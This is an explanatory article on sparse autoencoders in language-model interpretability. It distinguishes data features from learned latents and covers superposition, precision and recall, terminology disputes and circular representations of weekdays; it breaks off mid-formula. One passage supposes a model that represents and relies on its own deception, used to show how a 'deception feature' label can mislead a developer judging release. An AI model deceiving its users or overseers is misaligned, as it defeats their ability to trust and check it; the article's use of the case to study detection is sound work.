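# Features of the data and latents of sparse autoencoders: the distinction, and when the two match

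## Sparse autoencoders and the units they learn

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few pieces from the thousands or millions it has learned. Many of these pieces look meaningful. For example, one appears when the text is in Arabic script, and another when it mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers use SAEs to study what a model uses in its computations, and they commonly call the learned pieces "features".

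"Feature" is also used more broadly to mean a property that inputs have or lack, or have to some degree, such as being in Arabic, expressing a positive sentiment or starting with the letter S. The learned units of an SAE are not features in this sense, and are called latents. A latent matches a feature if it fires where the feature is present and carries the model's encoding of it. Whether a particular latent does so is an empirical question, and answering it starts with the SAE's inputs and training objective.

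### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token, and later layers use these vectors. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, examined a one-layer model whose vectors had 512 entries, one for each neuron.

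Reading such a vector neuron by neuron works badly. One neuron in that model, for example, responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent features as directions in the space of activation vectors, and a direction can involve many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of all features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. In the classic example from word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

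Researchers still disagree about how far the hypothesis holds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form (all features that a network uses are directions) from a weak one (some are). GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B provide counterexamples to the strong form, since both arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form almost certainly false, but accepts that directions approximate some human-interpretable features. The weak form is hard to refute, but Lee and colleagues point out that finding a direction for one feature in one model doesn't guarantee that there is one for another feature, or for the same feature in another model.

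In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions. If features are directions, it can do this by using directions that are only *nearly* perpendicular. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions is far larger and grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, with each feature absent four times in five, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, the presence of one feature looks like a faint presence, or absence,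 of others. This interference causes little error for rare features because they seldom occur together.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) bounds this trade-off. Suppose that at most k out of m features are present at once, and that each feature must be recoverable, up to a small error, as a weighted sum of the neurons. Then a number of neurons on the order of k² log m is enough, and a nearly matching lower bound shows that far fewer would not be. Since m enters only through its logarithm, a layer can store a number of features exponential in its number of neurons. The number of neurons needed grows much faster with k, roughly quadrupling when k doubles.

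### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If activation vectors are sums of a few directions from a large set, one could try to recover those directions from a large number of vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) noted that this is the mathematical problem of sparse dictionary learning. An SAE is an approximate method for this problem that takes little compute but has no guarantee of success. Bricken and colleagues had stronger algorithms available but chose the SAE, partly because it scales to very large datasets and partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

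An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers f(x), one for each latent, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets (biases), and σ is a function that sets many of the entries to zero. A latent consists of one row of W_enc, with its bias, and one column of W_dec. A latent fires when its entry in f(x) is above zero. The encoder row and its bias determine when the latent fires and how strongly, and the decoder column is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires.

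Three choices of σ are common. ReLU, which Bricken and colleagues used, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used it at OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned positive threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced it for SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) counts JumpReLU and BatchTopK among the state-of-the-art designs. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that picks the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

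Training adjusts the weights to make a loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and its approximation. The second is a sparsity penalty, where S is either the sum of the latents' activations (the L1 penalty) or the number of latents that fire (the L0 penalty). The constant λ sets the trade-off between reducing reconstruction error and using fewer latents. As a side effect, the L1 penalty also weakens the activations of the latents that do fire. TopK needs no penalty because K already caps the number of latents that fire.

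Suppose a sparse autoencoder has two input dimensions and three latents. Let its decoder directions be the unit vectors (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). Let the encoder rows be the same three vectors, with zero biases and ReLU as σ. For the input x = (2, 0), the three encoder rows give 2, −1.2 and −1.2. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only latent 1 fires, at strength 2. The decoder outputs 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), so the reconstruction is exact.

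An input that contains the first two directions, each at strength 2, is x = 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, 1.6).

| Latent | Encoder output | After ReLU | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| 2 | −0.48 + 1.28 = 0.8 | 0.8 | (−0.48, 0.64) |
| 3 | −0.48 − 1.28 = −1.76 | 0 | nothing |

The right two latents fire, but at 0.8 instead of the true strength of 2. The reconstruction is (0.32, 0.64), which points in the right direction but has 40% of the right length, and the squared error is 1.15. The error comes from interference. The two directions partly cancel, and each encoder row has a negative dot product with the other direction, which lowers its latent's activation.

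Changing the encoder rows to (1, 0.75) for latent 1 and (0, 1.25) for latent 2 would correct the error on this input. Both latents would read exactly 2, because each row is perpendicular to the other latent's decoder direction. Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, a vector can read a feature accurately only if it is nearly perpendicular to the directions representing other features. It need not match the direction representing its own feature, so a latent's encoder row and decoder column can differ. However, the new row for latent 1 fails when directions 1 and 3 occur together at strength 2. It gives −0.4, so the latent stays at zero although its direction is present. Two dimensions are too few for three directions that can occur in any pair, so an SAE works only as long as such pairs are rare.

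Real SAEs are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on their 512-neuron layer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of Anthropic's. About 65% of the latents in that largest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models that outside researchers can use.

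### How latents get their names

An SAE is trained only on activation vectors. Its loss does not refer to Arabic, bridges or any other feature, and it receives no labels saying which texts have which properties. The standard set-up does not use the larger model's predictions in training either. Gao and colleagues tested their latents on 61 labelled yes-or-no datasets, on matters such as sentiment and language. The best single latent for these tasks improved as training went on, even though the labels were used only for testing.

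Training produces a numbered list of latents, and researchers have to work out afterwards what each one represents. Templeton and colleagues labelled latent 31,164,353 of the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet "Golden Gate Bridge" only after running a large body of text through the model and looking at the 20 passages on which the latent fired most strongly. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this procedure MaxAct and describes it as the most straightforward way to explain a latent. Another method lists the output words that the latent's decoder direction most promotes. Researchers can read the passages and write the explanation themselves, but with millions of latents the only practical option is to have a language model write it.

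However, a latent's strongest activations may not be typical. The Golden Gate Bridge latent also fires, more weakly, on related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. A name based on the top passages is a guess about the other passages the latent fires on, and checking it requires measurements.

### Measuring a latent against a feature

Precision is the share of a latent's firings on which the feature is present. One latent from Bricken and colleagues' SAE fires on Arabic script with a precision of 81%, which is high given that the script makes up just 0.13% of the training tokens. The latent's precision is 25% for its faintest activations and 98% for those above 5.

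Recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. In a sample of texts, the Arabic-script latent missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different latent fired in exactly those places.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. Suppose a text has 150 tokens that start with S, and a latent fires on 100 tokens, 90 of which start with S. Its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.72. Gao and colleagues apply precision and recall the other way round, to score how well an explanation predicts the latent, so their recall corresponds to precision as defined above.

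L0 is the average number of latents active per input. It is 1.5 over the two inputs of the worked example, and below 300 per token for each of the SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. L0 describes the SAE as a whole and does not show whether any particular latent has the right name.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train, with labels, to read a feature from activations. Lee and colleagues describe a well-known example, a model trained on records of Othello games. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% at the model's fourth layer. The probes' success depended on which feature the experimenters had thought to label. With an SAE, researchers don't have to propose a feature in advance and can identify what it has learned after training.

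Ablating a latent means setting its contribution to zero and seeing how the model's output changes. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic-script latent on a short Arabic passage, the model got worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting a full stop. Because the SAE was not trained on the model's outputs, such results are separate evidence that the latent is related to the model's own workings and not merely to a pattern in the text.

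That latent appears in *Towards Monosemanticity* under the heading "Arabic Script Feature". Bricken and colleagues used "features" both for the learned directions and, on the same pages, for the properties of the data that a network may hold in superposition. Templeton and colleagues also called the units of the SAE's hidden layer "features"; later in 2024, Lieberum and colleagues called them "latents" instead.

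## Three meanings of the word "feature"

Bricken and colleagues used "features" in two senses, as is common. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind distinguishes three in a post titled *'Feature' is overloaded terminology*. A feature can be an attribute of the input, such as being in English. It can be the pattern of activity by which a network represents that attribute, for instance a direction in layer 32. It can also be an element of a method for finding such patterns, such as a learned unit of an SAE. A researcher can therefore use all three meanings in one sentence, writing that a network represents features of its input with linear features, and that feature 3242 of an SAE recovers them well.

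Smith calls this sloppy at best. At worst, he argues, it assumes that the SAE's units are interpretable or useful, since the name already presents them as what researchers hoped to find. He would keep "feature" for the attribute and its representation, and call the SAE's unit a "latent". One can then say that a model uses a linear representation for a Golden Gate Bridge feature and that a latent recovers it well. The second statement is clearly a claim that could be false. This wording also shows that "representation" can name the pattern of activity, so "feature" need only mean the attribute.

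Smith's team had already adopted the new term in *Gemma Scope*, without much explanation. In that paper, Lieberum and colleagues call the columns of the decoder matrix "latents" to distinguish them from the conceptual features that are hypothesized to make up a model's activation vectors. They acknowledge in a footnote that earlier papers, including some of their own, normally used "feature" for both. Their introduction still describes the release as containing more than 30 million "learned features".

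### One feature, three questions

Smith uses numbers as an example. One can ask whether a network has any localised representation of numbers. If it does, one still has to find out how many dimensions the representation takes up, where in the model it is, and whether it has some geometric structure, such as a line or a circle. Answering those questions still doesn't settle whether a latent in a particular SAE describes the representation well.

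A model may not encode every property of its data. For example, the number of letters so far in a text is either prime or not, but knowing which hardly helps to predict the next word, so training is unlikely to make a language model encode it. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network on data with five features. When these features were common, the network's two-dimensional vectors kept only two of them. An SAE trained on those vectors could not have a latent that matched any of the other three, however many latents it had.

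A model may not use a feature even when a probe can read it from the activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss an example from BERT, an older Google language model, in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. A linear probe can tell a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy. One group of researchers found that similar probes could also learn random labels, so some of this success may be memorisation. Another group found no correlation between how accurately probes could read a property and how much that property mattered to the model's task. BERT's activations clearly contain information about parts of speech, but the probe's accuracy alone cannot show that BERT represents parts of speech in the stronger sense of relying on that information.

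The SAE's format can rule out a match with any single latent. Each latent adds only one direction to the reconstruction, so no single latent can trace the whole of GPT-2 small's circle of weekdays, though several together can. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that a cluster of GPT-2 latents forms such a circle when it reconstructs the activations for weekday names. A search for a single weekday latent would therefore fail, even though the SAE has captured the representation.

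One feature may also have several representations, and therefore several latents. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe how this could happen. Suppose that a layer adds to each token's vector a transformed copy of the previous token's vector:

t′ᵢ = tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁

If v is the direction for toxic content, a toxic token contributes v to its own new vector and Av to the next token's vector, where A is a fixed matrix. If A is random, these two directions will probably be nearly perpendicular, and an SAE trained on such vectors would tend to learn two latents for each of the m features. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates "echo" vectors and leave open how common they are in real networks. The number of features here depends on how one words them, since "toxic" is one property, while "this token is toxic" and "the previous token is toxic" are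 two.

Finally, a model may represent something that no latent captures. Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. The larger SAE has a latent for the phrase "make sure". They searched for a counterpart in the smaller one using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The closest decoder directions had a similarity of only about 0.3. They then compared how well each SAE reconstructs GPT-2's activations on inputs where the "make sure" latent is active and on inputs where it is inactive.

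| SAE | Average squared error, latent silent | Average squared error, latent firing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

The smaller SAE's error rises twice as much. The pattern was similar on average across all 657 latents of the larger SAE that had no close counterpart in the smaller one. So the activations contain something connected with "make sure" that the smaller SAE fails to reconstruct. A researcher who had only that SAE might wrongly conclude that GPT-2 does not represent the phrase. The comparison does not show that GPT-2 uses what the smaller SAE misses.

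A larger SAE would not capture everything that a smaller one misses. Wattenberg and Viégas point to evidence that some language models link two tokens, such as an object and its owner, by giving both the same identifying vector. These vectors could be effectively random from one text to the next, as long as different identifiers are far apart. An SAE would then have no recurring direction to learn, even though the model depends on the information. Wattenberg and Viégas use the term "dark matter" for representations that standard methods cannot easily find.

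### Which properties count

If a feature is a property of the input, a definition still has to specify which properties count. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which would make an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" as good a feature as "cat" or "car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude any chemical structure that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, might use but nobody understands yet. The third, which they adopted provisionally, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, as vision models do for curves. They admit that this definition is slightly circular and don't insist on it.

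The definition of "feature" determines what it takes to show that a latent matches one. If every function of the input is a feature, then so is the latent's firing pattern, because the input determines whether the latent fires. Every latent would then trivially detect a feature perfectly. Under the definition in terms of a sufficiently large network, the claim that a latent matches a feature is informative but hard to check, because nobody has such a network. In practice, researchers can only check for matches with features that they can put into words and recognise in new texts.

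That is a limit on testing, and there may well be features we can't test for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, allow for such features. They define a "concept" as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and they treat only some concepts as interpretable. On this approach, AlphaFold's chemical structure would be a feature of proteins before any chemist described it, and would become interpretable afterwards.

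Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation is linear also depends on what one takes the features to be. GPT-2's circle is a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis if the feature is the day of the week. One could instead count horizontal and vertical position on the circle as two features. Each would then have its own direction, and the circle would no longer be a counterexample, but nobody would have thought to look for these features in a text.

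"The data" can also refer to more than one body of text. The model learns from one, the SAE may learn from another, and researchers may test the latents on a third. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of their SAEs for Gemma 2 on text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data, and they left out the markers for the beginning and end of a text. Leask and colleagues fed GPT-2 at most 128 tokens at a time when they collected activations, so no activation in their SAEs' training data could depend on a word 200 tokens earlier. A model could represent a feature found only in long documents, but an SAE trained this way would never receive an example of it.

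The choice of text also affects which latents an SAE learns, so a list of its latents describes the text at least as much as the model. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) list latents for postal reform and North Dakota from an SAE trained on US Congress speeches, and latents for "how to" instructions and cats from one trained on news headlines.

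If two properties always occur together in the data, no method can tell them apart using that data alone. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic. If every negative text in a collection is about politics and every positive one is about sport, a latent that fires on the negative texts has the same precision and recall for "negative" as for "about politics". Distinguishing the two would require a positive text about politics or a negative one about sport.

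Wattenberg and Viégas find it most helpful to think of a feature as a unit of data that is useful for later computation. A feature can describe the input, such as "apple", belong to intermediate processing, such as "food and hunger", or describe what the system is about to do, such as "open mouth". They compare these three kinds of feature to the sensory, internal and motor areas of a nervous system, but warn that a network may not keep the three separate.

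In a language model, a feature of the output might be that the next word is likely to be a verb. This is technically still a property of the input, because the input determines a fixed model's prediction. But it is defined relative to that model, so nobody can label it reliably from the text alone. A matching latent might fire on a recipe, a contract and a line of dialogue that have nothing in common except that each breaks off where the model predicts a verb. Wattenberg and Viégas suspect that researchers often try to explain such units in terms of the input when they represent something about the computation or the output. They think this may also help explain why the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour is sometimes a poor one for changing it. A probe may pick up a property of the input that is only roughly correlated with the property of the output that matters.

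### Vehicle and content

Philosophers have long distinguished the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal symbol or signal, from its content, which is the external condition it stands for. With the written word "cat", the marks on the page are the vehicle and cats are the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes means the vehicle and sometimes the content. In Smith's list, the vehicle is the network's pattern of activity and the content is the attribute of the input.

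Separating contents from vehicles also separates two lines of research. The first is about which contents models represent, for example whether language models represent causal facts about the world or only how words are distributed, and which properties of their users they represent. The second is about vehicles, for example when models use single neurons and when they use directions across many neurons, and how vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for whole facts.

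Features differ from contents because a text can have a feature that nothing represents, such as a prime number of letters, while a content is always the content of some vehicle. A vehicle can also misrepresent, as when a signal for cats fires in response to a dog but is still a signal for cats. This possibility of error makes imperfect precision harder to interpret. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent also fires weakly on other bridges and monuments. The representation behind it may have the Golden Gate Bridge as its content and sometimes respond by mistake, or its content may be famous landmarks in general, with the bridge as the clearest case.

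Deciding between these readings takes a theory of content, the philosophers' term for an account of what makes a vehicle stand for cats and not for dogs or cat-shaped things. Counting firings is not enough. Williams and colleagues list some candidates for what determines content: the vehicle's relation to inputs, to outputs, to training examples and to other vehicles. They describe how the philosopher Harding turned such theories into criteria for choosing probes and interventions. Harding argues that one common technique, deleting a feature from the activations by repeated projection, cannot distinguish the content researchers have in mind from a confounding one.

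Williams and colleagues also take up the philosopher David Chalmers's point that general talk of "features" hides differences between kinds of content. A network might represent an object, a property or an entire fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Some texts have the property of mentioning Paris or of stating this fact, but the fact itself is not a property of any text.

An SAE latent is part of the SAE, so it is neither a vehicle nor a content of the model, which computes the same outputs whether or not anyone has trained an SAE on it. The latent's decoder direction lies in the model's activation space and may coincide with one of the model's vehicles, but that is a hypothesis about the model. Distinguishing vehicles from contents therefore resolves one ambiguity in "feature" but not the one that most concerned Smith. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has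 a single correct division into parts. If they are right, more than one set of latents could be useful.

### Direction or encoder–decoder pair

Even "latent" has two meanings. Lieberum and colleagues define a latent as a decoder direction, while Leask and colleagues define it in their glossary as an encoder–decoder pair. Neither group keeps strictly to its definition. Lieberum and colleagues write about which latents are active on an input, but the encoder determines this, not the decoder direction alone. Leask and colleagues train a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and call those directions latents.

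The difference matters because two SAEs can have the same decoder direction and fire on different inputs. In the two-dimensional example with three latents, suppose two SAEs differ only in latent 1's encoder row, which is the original (1, 0) in one and the changed (1, 0.75) in the other. When directions 1 and 3 occur together at strength 2, the original row gives 0.8, so latent 1 fires, but with the changed row it does not. If a latent is a direction, the two SAEs share latent 1, but its recall differs between them, so the latent has no single recall. If a latent is an encoder–decoder pair, the two SAEs have different latents, and the one with the changed row misses an occurrence of the feature.

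Encoder rows and decoder columns diverge in practice. Lieberum and colleagues start training with the two identical, then let them change separately. Their encoder also learns a separate firing threshold for each latent. They keep every decoder column at length 1, so a column carries no information about how strongly its latent fires.

Researchers usually name a latent after the passages on which it fires, which is evidence about its encoder. When they amplify the latent to change the model's behaviour, they add its decoder direction. A name can therefore be right about the encoder and wrong about the decoder, or the reverse, and the latent matches the named feature only if the name is right about both. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses "feature directions" for the decoder weights, but its title describes a fault in when the latent activates. A latent that fired on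 coffins could still have a decoder direction that made the model talk about coffee.

The same issue arises when comparing SAEs. Bricken and colleagues judged two latents similar if they fired similarly. Leask and colleagues compared decoder directions instead, because this takes less computation and reflects what a latent adds to the reconstruction. For their SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, one measure accounted for 87% of the variance in the other among pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. That supports using directions to identify near-duplicates. It is weaker evidence about less similar pairs, such as the "make sure" latent and its nearest neighbours, at about 0.3, because a latent with a different direction might still fire on many of the same inputs.

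### Other definitions in use

Some researchers deliberately use "feature" for the SAE's unit. For Peng and colleagues, a feature is one of the numbers by which a network represents an input, and in an SAE it is the activation of a single latent. This is close to an older usage in machine learning, where features are the numbers a classifier receives. Peng and colleagues call a property of the input a "concept", and an "interpretable feature" is one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. These terms still distinguish latents from properties of the data, and they leave open whether a given latent is interpretable. An interpretable feature in this sense only has to track the concept, and need not capture how the model itself represents it. This suits their purpose because they recommend SAEs for discovering unknown patterns, such as which properties of a headline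 predict clicks, and a latent can be useful for that even if the model doesn't rely on it.

Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, so that raising or suppressing the activation should change the model's behaviour with respect to that concept. An SAE's unit counts as a feature only if it meets both conditions. Yet their survey also lists "dead features" among the problems of SAEs. These units never fire, so they don't predict a concept or affect the model's behaviour, and therefore don't meet the survey's definition of a feature.

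Passing the test also would not show that researchers had found the whole representation. Barez and colleagues note that a single direction can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests, but that the model may also encode refusal in other layers and components.

Joshi and colleagues define a feature as "simply a subspace" of the space of representations, and say that further evidence is needed to determine whether the subspace means anything. By this definition, even a randomly chosen direction is a feature. They note that other researchers have used the word for single neurons, directions, elements of an SAE's dictionary and parts of a circuit (a subnetwork that contributes to some behaviour). They think these different uses reflect real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

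| Source | What "feature" means | Usual word for an SAE's unit |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | an attribute of the input, or a network's representation of it | latent |
| Leask and colleagues | an interpretable property of the input that the model computes | latent |
| Peng and colleagues | a number that a network computes to represent an input | feature |
| Barez and colleagues | a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it | feature |
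| Joshi and colleagues | any subspace of the space of representations | SAE feature |

The same sentence can claim much more under one of these definitions than under another. "This SAE contains 16,000 features" is true by construction under Peng and colleagues' definition, but under Barez and colleagues' definition it means that 16,000 causal tests succeeded.

### A dispute about words?

One could object that this is only a dispute about a word. Peng and colleagues call the SAE's units features, but they define the term at the start, so it need not mislead anyone. Bricken and colleagues use "feature" for two things, but they also test their latents with ablations. Readers who know the field can usually tell which meaning a writer intends.

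We can test the objection by removing the word "feature" and seeing whether any disagreement is left. Joshi and colleagues consider a case in which researchers identify a "deception feature" in a language model. Without the word, the claim could be that one latent of an SAE fires mostly on text about deception. It could also be that the model represents that it is deceiving someone and relies on that representation to do so. Researchers can support the claim about the latent by reading the passages it fires on. To support the claim about the model, they would also need interventions and a good reason to think that the model is representing its own deception rather than deception as a topic. A developer deciding whether to release the model would want to know which claim is true.

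In the phrase "more than 30 million learned features", "features" means latents. The number follows from the widths that Lieberum and colleagues chose for their SAEs, so it isn't a discovery about the Gemma 2 models. On layer 12 of the smallest model, they trained SAEs of seven widths, from about 16,000 latents to about a million, which adds up to about 2.1 million latents for one set of activations. They say that many of the 30 million probably overlap.

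Treating latents as features can also hide a possible explanation. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which studies what networks lose as they learn new tasks, describes a feature by an activation and a vector. For larger networks, it uses the SAE's encoder output as the activation and the decoder column as the vector. The paper makes this substitution openly and calls the column only "analogous" to the feature's vector. But suppose researchers keep the same SAE and find that a latent stops firing after the network is trained further. The network may have lost the feature, or it may still represent the feature along a slightly different direction that the old encoder row no longer detects. Researchers who equate the latent with the feature have no way to describe the second possibility.

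So the objection holds for the choice of word but not for the distinction. Researchers can use either convention if they keep claims about latents separate from claims about features of the data, but a better word does not guarantee that they will. For example, Leask and colleagues separate the two in their glossary, but the same glossary defines "novel latents" as "features in a larger SAE". The word "latent" can also mislead readers from causal representation learning, a neighbouring field in which latent factors are the real hidden causes that generate the data. These readers might assume that an SAE latent corresponds to something real in the data, which Smith wanted the term to leave open.

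Someone replying to Smith's post hoped that the rest of the field would adopt his terminology. But in 2026 Joshi and colleagues still described the dominant meaning of "feature" as an element of an SAE's dictionary. People who use the word this way as more than a label assume that models represent features as directions and that training for sparsity recovers those directions.

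## Why a trained autoencoder does not show that its latents are features

These two assumptions belong to a longer argument, which the phrase "SAE feature" lets people skip. It has four premises:

1. Every activation vector is a sparse sum of fixed directions, one for each feature that the model represents.
2. An SAE whose decoder columns are those directions has the lowest possible loss.
3. Training finds that SAE.
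4. The feature that each direction represents is the one named in the latent's label.

If all four are true, the decoder column of a latent labelled "deception" is the model's own direction for deception. Anyone who calls the latent "the deception feature" assumes all four, which is why Smith warned that this usage can beg the question.

A developer who hears that an SAE has found the deception feature in her company's model will probably conclude that the model represents deception. If the latent does not fire while the model answers a question, she may conclude that no deception was involved, because she assumes the latent fires whenever the feature is present. If ablating the latent does not change the answer, she may conclude that the answer did not depend on deception, because she assumes nothing else in the activations carries the feature.

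That last assumption comes from the words "one for each feature". If the model also represents deception along another direction, ablating the latent will not remove it. The four premises are not enough to justify the assumption about silence, because they are about directions, and the encoder determines when a latent fires. As the two-dimensional example showed, a latent whose decoder column is exactly right can still fail to fire on an input that contains its direction.

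Every premise of this argument can be doubted. The model may not give each feature a single direction, and if it does, training may not find those directions. Either problem would be enough to make the argument fail. The loss also rewards few firings as well as accurate reconstruction, so the true directions may not minimise it. Finally, labels are usually based on a latent's strongest activations, which may not be representative of the rest.

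### Representations with several dimensions

GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle, which contradicts the first premise unless the circle's two coordinates count as separate features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported the circle and proposed a test for when counting the coordinates separately is justified.

They call a representation reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into two parts that either vary independently or never occur together. A representation of places might split into latitude and longitude, which are roughly independent. A representation of dog breeds might split into one direction per breed, with only one active at a time. A circle of the days of the week does not split in either way. If Monday is at (1, 0), then a horizontal position of 1 forces the vertical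 position to be 0, so the coordinates are not independent. Both coordinates are also well away from zero for most days, so they do occur together. By this test, the circle is one two-dimensional representation, not two one-dimensional ones.

Engels and colleagues looked for such representations by grouping an SAE's decoder columns by cosine similarity, setting all latents outside one group to zero, and examining the shape of what remained. Besides the weekday circles, they found circles for months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and one for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the results suggest that these models use them for calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday.

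The sparsity penalty helps explain why an SAE divides a circle among many latents. Suppose that four latents point right, up, left and down. To reconstruct a point at 45° on the unit circle, the latents for right and up must both fire at about 0.71, for a total of 1.41. A fifth latent that points at 45° could reconstruct the point alone, at strength 1. This lowers both the L0 and the L1 penalty and leaves the reconstruction just as accurate. If the circle represents the seven days of the week, seven latents could reconstruct every day with only one latent active at a time. The latent for Monday would need a threshold above 0.62 to stay inactive on Sunday and Tuesday, because the points for those days have a component of about 0.62 in its direction.

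Each of these latents might match a feature such as "is Monday", but a list of their labels would leave out the order of the days. The model needs that order if it uses the circle to count days.

A recent result makes the seven-latent description more plausible than it seemed in 2024. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the model uses positions between the days. They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each day, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved the activation along this curve in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days.

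Engels and colleagues had suggested that the gaps represent the time of day, since early hours shift the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but they were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Adding a phrase unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of a similar size. Moving the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. The activations also clustered around seven positions in web text. The model therefore seems to have seven separate states arranged in a circle. This still contradicts the idea of one direction for "day of the week", but it fits fairly well with one latent per day.

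Other features seem to vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for age, temperature and colour in Llama 3.1 8B, with similar values close together. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations from one average position to another, outputs such as the model's descriptions of temperature changed smoothly. They also report smooth changes between Wednesday and Thursday, where Gupta and colleagues found steps. The choice of layer may explain some of the disagreement, because Gupta and colleagues saw much smoother changes when they intervened at layer 28, close to the output.

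An SAE can reconstruct a manifold in two ways. A small, fixed group of latents can span the space that contains it, with the same latents firing for every value. Or each latent can cover a short stretch of the manifold, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. For temperature, tiling might give separate latents for freezing, mild and hot weather. The SAEs they examined mixed the two solutions, with many redundant latents firing, some for a narrow range of values and others for a broad one. Looking at one of these latents alone gives a partial view of the feature, and can suggest a meaning that the whole group does not have. An SAE that reconstructs the activations well must preserve the shape of the manifold, but researchers have to work out which latents belong together before they can see that shape.

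### How many latents one manifold can take

Tiling could also leave fewer latents for other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as the problem of dividing N latents among features so as to minimise

Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), where Σ nᵢ = N

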